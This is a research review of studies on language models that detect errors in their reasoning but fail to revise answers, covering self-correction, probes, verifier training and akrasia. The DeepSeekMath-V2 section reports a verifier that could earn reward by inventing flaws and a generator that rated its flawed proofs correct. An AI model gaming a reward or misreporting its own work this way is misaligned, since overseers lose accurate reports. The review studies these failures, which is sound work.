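Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models do after they first reach an answer to a math problem. They marked every candidate answer in each response and compared it with the next. In more than 90 percent of comparisons, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Most models corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 2 percent of comparisons. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

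The 2 percent figure understates how useful the checking is, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer, its average score fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Continuing therefore recovered about a fifth of the answers that would have been wrong. The study also leaves out any error that a model fixes before it states an answer. If a model writes "7 × 12 = 74. Wait, 84" and then gives 69, the study counts 69 as a correct first answer.

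Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that contained a corrected mistake, from none to all. In the two models they trained, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning, like consistency fine-tuning, mostly improved the first answer. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, while the gain from later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

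### Knowing that the reasoning has gone wrong

A model may leave a wrong answer unchanged because it fails to detect the error, but it may also fail to recover from reasoning it can identify as irrelevant. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output a question together with reasoning about a completely different question, and asked which question the reasoning addressed. The larger models were almost always right. But when they placed the same kind of reasoning at the start of the model's own and let it continue, accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case by 92 percent of its original level.

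The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, often failed to recover even when the researchers inserted only the first tenth of the irrelevant reasoning. In 28 of the 30 failures they read, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it also reconsidered at least once, but it checked details of the wrong problem without identifying it as the wrong problem. An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped more, but after wrong reasoning about the right question, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

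Only the cases with irrelevant reasoning clearly show models recognizing a problem but failing to act on it. The models were poor at identifying reasoning that addressed the right question but contained errors, so they may have failed to recover from it because they hadn't noticed the errors.

### The know-act gap

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, March 2026) measured a similar gap for flawed questions. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a collection of 543 and then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that Jake could not hold more cards than there were.

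The researchers collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions from students and tested four models on 1,000 of them. They asked each question plainly, then with a hint to mention any issue that prevented an answer, and then with a direct request to say whether there was such an issue. The table shows how often the models recognized the flaw, in percent:

| | Plain question | With a hint | Asked directly |
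|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| **Mixtral-8x7B** | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

All 1,000 questions were flawed, so the gap could partly reflect a tendency to find problems when asked. The errors were also in the questions rather than in the model's own work.

Ahn and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-72B on its own outputs. For each training question, they collected the model's normal answer and its verdict on the question, and started each with a different marker. The retrained model first writes one of the two markers, which is meant to commit it to answering or to diagnosing. When asked plainly, it recognized 67.8 percent of the flaws, up from 10.8 percent before retraining. Its scores on two ordinary reasoning tests changed by about a point or less.

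It's less clear that the marker controls what follows. For a version trained on GPT-4's outputs, the researchers recorded which marker came first and what the model then wrote. On the flawed questions, 96 percent of replies with the diagnosis marker contained a diagnosis, but so did 55 percent of those with the answer marker. On sound questions about causation, only 17 percent of replies with the diagnosis marker contained a diagnosis. What the model wrote therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the marker. Forcing the model to use each marker in turn on the same questions would show how much the marker affects the reply.

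### Training a model against its own verifier

Rewarding right answers doesn't work for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs instead. It lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first the reward depended only on matching human experts' scores, so the verifier could earn full reward for a correct score even if it invented the problems it listed. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether those problems existed.

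They also trained a generator to write proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. So they made its assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the assessment)

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's. If the format is right and the assessment is otherwise sound, the four extreme cases are:

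| | Generator scores its proof 1 | Generator scores its proof 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rigorous proof** | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| **Fundamentally flawed proof** | 0 | 0.24 |

A generator still receives a reward of 0.24 for reporting that it failed to prove a theorem, but it receives far more if it repairs the proof before finishing. This encourages it both to look for flaws and to fix them.

The model's proofs for problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad improved as the researchers allowed more rounds of self-assessment and revision, up to eight attempts in all. With much more computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

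Shao and colleagues compared more rounds of revision with fewer, but did not compare revision with generating the same number of fresh proofs. They also report that on the problems the model did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. The model therefore still failed to fix errors it had identified, even though its verdicts had improved.

### Recognized errors in late 2026

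Two studies from November 2026 show newer models leaving problems in place after noticing them. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They looked for responses where a model noted in its written reasoning that its current answer conflicted with a clue. Depending on the model, between 33 and 67 percent of these responses contained no effective revision. The figure was 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

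A revision counted as effective if it improved the answer, the use of clues or the fit between the two, so these figures don't measure how often answers went uncorrected. They are also uncertain for closed models that show little of their reasoning, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose visible reasoning averaged only 105 characters per puzzle.

To find out whether the earlier reasoning was holding the models back, Guo and colleagues restarted two Qwen models from points where they had noticed a conflict and their answer was wrong. In one condition the models kept their earlier reasoning, and in the other they saw only the puzzle and a summary of the clues and the conflict:

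| | Wrong answers | Changed | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept** | 60 | 26 | 6 (23%) |
| **Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed** | 60 | 45 | 11 (24%) |
| **Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept** | 44 | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| **Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed** | 44 | 40 | 7 (18%) |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models changed wrong answers far more often, but the new answers were no more likely to be right. Most of the extra changes were miscorrections. The earlier text helps explain why models keep their answers, but not why they fail to find better ones.

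In the other study, the models had sometimes already found a better answer. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual puzzles that they solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. The researchers traced each of 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the picture. The models questioned that belief in 89.4 percent of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5 percent. In 58 attempts they worked out the right solution, and in 36 of those they went back to the first, wrong belief. One model calculated where a falling block would land and stated the result as its conclusion. But because it was unsure how far the block would fall, it then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start.

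These percentages don't show how often doubt fails to lead to a correction, because the sample includes only failed attempts, and a model that doubted its belief and corrected it would usually have succeeded. The strongest models may also fail for other reasons. Misperceiving the screen caused 57 percent of the failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that four small open models failed mainly because they did not notice errors while reasoning, rather than because they failed to act on errors they had noticed. When the researchers inserted an expression of low confidence, the models turned away from wrong paths. But even when the error's location was known, they solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems.

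### Telling a used verdict from a rehearsed second attempt

Training can make second answers better without making them depend on the first. SCoRe's first stage could have this effect, since it improves the second answer while keeping the first near its old quality. There is some evidence that SCoRe's second answers do depend on the first. They scored 64.4 percent on MATH, while a model trained only to give one good answer scored 61.8. In a separate test with 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first attempts and half as revisions raised it by 10.5. But SCoRe doesn't require the model to give a verdict on its first answer, so neither result shows that such a judgment guided the second.

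A more direct test keeps the question and the first answer the same and changes only the verdict. At a temperature above zero, a model often gives different verdicts on the same answer. The tester can paste each verdict into a separate copy of the conversation and ask for a revision. For the answer of 59 pencils, the model might call it correct in one verdict, point out the error in 7 × 12 = 74 in another, and wrongly blame the subtraction in a third.

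The tester then counts how many answers change and how many of the changed ones are right. For 100 wrong answers, three kinds of model might produce these invented results:

| | Verdict: wrong, true step blamed | Verdict: wrong, other step blamed | Verdict: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rehearsed second attempt** | 60 changed, 20 right | 60 changed, 20 right | 60 changed, 20 right |
| **Verdict only prompts a change** | 90 changed, 30 right | 90 changed, 30 right | 30 changed, 10 right |
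| **Content of the verdict guides the repair** | 90 changed, 60 right | 90 changed, 20 right | 30 changed, 10 right |

The first model's verdict does not affect its answer. The second model uses its verdict to decide whether to try again, but a third of its changed answers are right regardless of the verdict. Gemma behaved much like the second model in the trivia experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. Only the third model uses the information in its verdict about the error.

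The tester should also replace the first answer, for example with a different wrong answer from another run. If the second answers stay the same, the model is probably not using the first one. The tester should include right answers too, because a model that changes its answer whenever a verdict calls it wrong will also change right answers to wrong ones when the verdict is mistaken. For a retrained model, the tester must use wrong answers that the model itself gave to new problems, since it can learn to correct the errors in its training examples and still repeat its own.

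## Deciding what the results show about the model's knowledge

Suppose a model writes that its answer of 59 pencils is wrong because of the step 7 × 12 = 74, and then writes 59 again. The model knew about the error and ignored what it knew only if the verdict was available when it wrote the second answer, and only if the verdict reflected some kind of knowledge and was not just a typical reply to a request to check.

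### Three senses of reaching the answer

A verdict can "reach" the next answer in three senses:

- **It is in the text.** The model reads the verdict as part of its input while it writes.
- **It is in the activations.** A probe can read the verdict there while the model writes.
- **It is a cause.** If a tester changes the verdict and nothing else, the model writes something different.

A model's verdict on its own answer can appear in its text or activations without affecting what it writes next. The model may be repeating a second attempt that it learned in training and would have written whatever the verdict was, or its activations may contain a signal that later layers don't use.

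A signal can affect a model's answer without affecting its verdict on that answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on self-correction, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses, and the information available to its self-assessment. An agent might have an internal signal that makes it keep sound conclusions when someone challenges them, while the process that produces its verdicts has no access to that signal. A tester who read only the verdicts would then underestimate how much the agent's information affects its answers.

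### Verdicts that come too late

When a tester asks a model to check a wrong answer it has already written, such as 59, the model may not have detected the error until then. A wrong answer followed by a correct verdict is therefore not evidence that the model disregarded its own judgment. Only a failed revision can be evidence of that, and only if the verdict was in the text or the activations while the model revised.

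In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze that it read as text. For 15 positions, they asked the model in separate queries whether each neighboring cell was a wall, and it was always right. Probes on the activations from its original choices of move were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction. The researchers warn that a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move. The probes may also have missed information that was there.

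Some information exists before the model answers. For example, Sun and colleagues found partial information about the right sum in Gemma's activations, but at that point the model had not yet written an answer to judge.

In long reasoning, the order of the text doesn't reliably show when the model settled on its answer. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text also announced the choice, the announcement usually came hundreds of tokens later. A doubt written in between appears before the answer, even though the model has already settled on it. Such a doubt could still change the answer, because the researchers could often reverse even a nearly certain choice by inserting one sentence.

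### Four explanations and what they predict

If the verdict was there in time and the revision still failed, at least four explanations are possible. Each predicts something different for the pencil problem:

| Explanation | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| **Uneven access to one store of knowledge** | Another way of asking gets 84 out of the model, and the same way of asking works on similar problems |
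| **Two partly separate abilities** | Some training or editing changes the model's checking but not its answering, and some does the reverse |
| **Responses to prompts, without knowledge** | With the wording fixed, the model rejects right and wrong answers equally often |
| **A judgment that loses to a stronger tendency** | Weakening the competing answer lets the right one through |

One model may need different explanations for different failures, so a result on arithmetic need not hold for trivia.

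### Uneven access to one store

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man named Jack who can't name the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. His memory works like a phone book sorted by name, which contains every number but is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. Elga and Rayo argue that a single list of beliefs can't describe Jack. They use an access table instead, which sets out the information he can use under each condition:

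| What Jack has to do | Information he can use |
|---|---|
| **Give the apartment for a name** | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| **Give the name for an apartment** | None |

GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on old basketball games, where it was better at recognizing the right score than at producing it. Uneven access would also explain why a hint can help without giving the answer away. People asked for an English word ending in "mt" often get stuck, even though they know how to spell "dreamt". Similarly, GPT-5.2 answered more image questions correctly when the prompt named the type of error in the faulty reasoning.

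An access table with a separate row for every prompt would fit any behavior without explaining it. Elga and Rayo accept that the conditions must be broad enough to give a systematic description. A tester can meet this requirement by filling in the table from one set of prompts and using it to predict the model's answers to another set.

Access tables also don't show how information becomes available. Elga and Rayo count information as accessible if a person can use it immediately, even if the person works it out on the spot. By that standard, a model that calculates 84 while checking has access to it, even if nothing in its activations represented 84 when it wrote 74. Finding out whether the model represented 84 earlier still requires a probe.

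### Two partly separate abilities

The patient D.F. could not describe the angle of a slot or hold up a card at the same angle. But when asked to put the card into the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. One explanation is that different brain systems guide the description and the movement. A language model might likewise produce an answer with one set of internal processes and judge it with another, as second-order theories of confidence propose.

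Training results give this idea some support. Chen and colleagues found that training models to solve math problems did not reliably make them better at judging. In *The Future of Facts*, models lost the ability to produce invented facts faster than they lost the ability to recognize them.

However, one ability can fail before another simply because it is harder. A fading memory may be too weak for recall but still strong enough for recognition. The case for separate abilities would be stronger if one edit damaged judging but not answering and another did the opposite. Kumaran and colleagues removed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but they measured only its verdicts, so the edit might have made its answers worse too. Liu's experiment suggests that the two abilities overlap somewhat, since erasing a signal linked to failure made Llama's medical answers less accurate.

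D.F.'s behavior alone doesn't show whether this explanation or uneven access is correct. Elga and Rayo also describe her with an access table, with one row for holding up the card and another for inserting it. The two explanations differ over what happens inside the brain or the network.

### Responses to prompts, without knowledge

Agolli points out that a model may write that software has a security flaw, and then write that its analysis doesn't justify this conclusion, simply because the two prompts were different. A request for an answer and a request for criticism each have typical replies, and these can conflict even if the model has no view on the software. The wording of a prompt does have a large effect. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 changed far more of its common-sense answers when told to find problems than when given neutral prompts.

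But the prompt's wording can't explain why verdicts differ between right and wrong answers when the prompt stays the same. Gemma approved its right answers to trivia questions more often than its wrong ones, and in a new conversation, GPT-5 could distinguish its working code from its failing code. Some information about correctness must have affected those verdicts.

It is still unclear whether that information counts as knowledge or belief. A smoke detector responds to smoke without believing there is a fire. Agolli proposes that a belief should serve as a premise in the agent's further reasoning and guide what it does. A yes-or-no answer in a separate conversation doesn't meet this standard, because the model does nothing with it. A verdict that the model uses to decide which step to redo comes closer.

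A tester who only wants to know whether the verdict affects the model's output can leave this question open.

### A judgment that loses to a stronger tendency

The philosopher Donald Davidson says people act from weakness of will when they intentionally do one thing while believing they could do something else that they judge to be better, all things considered. For example, someone might keep watching television while judging it best to go to bed. Philosophers also call this akrasia, and they use "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified.

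Answer thrashing, in which Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 48 after working out that the answer was 24, is the closest known parallel in a language model. The parallel is more than a metaphor because Anthropic found separate evidence of the competing tendency in the model's activations.

Without such evidence, this explanation could be given for any failed revision, because some stronger tendency could always be responsible. A tester therefore has to name the tendency in advance and show that weakening it helps. The comparison with weakness of will is also imperfect, because Davidson's account concerns intentional acts. Opus 4.6 wrote that it kept producing 48 by accident, which sounds more like a person who keeps calling a new colleague by their predecessor's name.

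### Right calculations, wrong choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-measured case. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, played a game in which it pressed one of several colored buttons at each of 50 steps. Each button gave a random reward around an average that the model had to discover. The researchers had the model calculate which button to press under a standard rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), and then press it. The rule adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, which shrinks as the model presses that button more often. A button that the model has never pressed has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button once.

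In one of the paper's worked examples, the rewards so far are 1.41 for green, 0.45 for red and −1.91 for blue. Adding a bonus of 1 to each gives 2.41, 1.45 and −0.91. Yellow and orange are untried, so the rule picks yellow. The greedy choice would be green, the best of the buttons tried so far.

The model's calculations identified the right button in 87 percent of decisions according to the main text, or 89 percent according to the appendix. In 58 percent of all decisions, the model calculated correctly but made the greedy choice, and in only 21 percent did it calculate correctly and make the best choice. So when its calculation was right, the model acted on it about a quarter of the time.

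These failures pass the timing test because the model wrote the calculation before it chose. They also look like cases in which a stronger tendency, to choose buttons that had already given high rewards, overrode the model's judgment. Such a greedy choice differs from the best one only while some button is untried, so the gap consists mostly of failures to try new buttons. When the software made the model try every button at the start, the model's results came close to those of the UCB rule.

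A less interesting explanation is that Gemma pressed green because its own calculation ranked green highest. The paper's worked example lists no value for the untried buttons and picks yellow by a separate rule. If Gemma also listed no value for untried buttons, and the scoring ignored them, a calculation could count as right because it ranked green highest.

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions on their own reasoning, with the payouts as rewards. After training, both earned closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points from about 40 percent. It also became less likely to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history. When the history contained few repetitions, the share of such choices fell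 from 70 to 35 percent.

According to the abstract, training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. These figures are weak support for this claim because they measure exploration, and the gap itself was measured in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. A trained model could try more buttons without following its own calculations any more closely.

### Having information and acting on it

In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how far a model's moves depart from the information it had. The maze was a nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

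They estimated the model's beliefs with probes that gave a probability for each possible state, such as being in a certain cell with the key. They estimated how much the model valued each state by fitting values to the moves it had made. The belief-action gap is then

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move made)

Suppose the probes give an 80 percent chance that the model is in cell A and a 20 percent chance that it is in cell B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving up is worth 1 from either. The expected value of moving right is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and that of moving up is 1. If the model moves up, the gap in expected value between its move and the best one is 0.6.

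A second quantity measures the loss due to uncertainty. If the model had certain information about which cell it was in, it would move right in A and up in B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. This is 0.2 more than the expected value of the best move under uncertainty. The two quantities add up to the total loss, which is 0.8 in this example.

The researchers compared moves that the model made without reasoning with moves it made after reasoning:

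| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief-action gap** | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| **Value of certainty** | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| **Total loss** | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by more than 40 percent, although the probes identified the model's position exactly only 13.1 percent of the time after reasoning, down from 34.8 percent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

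The gap may have shrunk partly because of the method. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves after it. On new states, the fitted values predicted 29.2 percent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Values that predict a model's moves well tend to rate those moves as the best available, so a better fit shrinks the gap by itself.

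Two other results don't depend on the fitted values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. The researchers also examined 161 points in the reasoning where the model's preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of them, all six of the model's reports about its current situation stayed correct.

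The study also compared editing the text with editing the activations. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 95 percent. Steering the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases.

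So the text strongly affected the model's choices. But the inserted sentence recommended the second choice whether or not it was a good move, so the experiment doesn't show that correct information has more influence than incorrect information. A mistaken verdict in the text might change the model's answer just as easily as an accurate one.

Okcu and colleagues write that the model may still have used the information even though their edits failed, and that their measures alone do not identify why a given decision failed. Their results also come from one model in one simple maze.

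Reasoning doesn't always bring a model's actions closer to what it has said. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values their advice on a personal dilemma should encourage, then had them give the advice with and without reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the match between stated values and advice in three of the models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. Checking and rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. Advice that leaves out a stated value isn't necessarily wrong, so this is weaker evidence about errors than the button game or the maze.

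### When keeping a rejected answer is right

These studies treat a mismatch between information and action as a failure. Agolli argues that keeping a conclusion one has judged unjustified can be a strength, because the judgment may be the mistake. The argument uses an invented example of 1,000 conclusions that a generally reliable critic has challenged. Only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent's verdicts are right about 920 of the 1,000, but a separate internal signal, which the verdicts can't draw on, determines which conclusions it keeps:

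| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept, and approved by the verdict** | 38 | 1 |
| **Kept, but rejected by the verdict** | 57 | 44 |

If the agent gave up every conclusion its verdicts rejected, it would lose 57 sound conclusions along with 44 unsound ones. The verdicts are over 90 percent accurate overall but wrong about most of the conclusions it would give up. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that a current model has a useful signal it can't use in its verdicts.

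The rejections are still useful in this example. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 percent of those it rejects are unsound, compared with 3 percent of those it approves. Agolli therefore recommends checking a conclusion when the agent rejects it, and withdrawing rejected conclusions automatically only if there is evidence that doing so helps. For a real model, that evidence has to come from the answers it would otherwise keep. GPT-4.1's self-correction on science questions shows the risk of acting without this evidence, since the model lost accuracy mainly by giving up correct answers.
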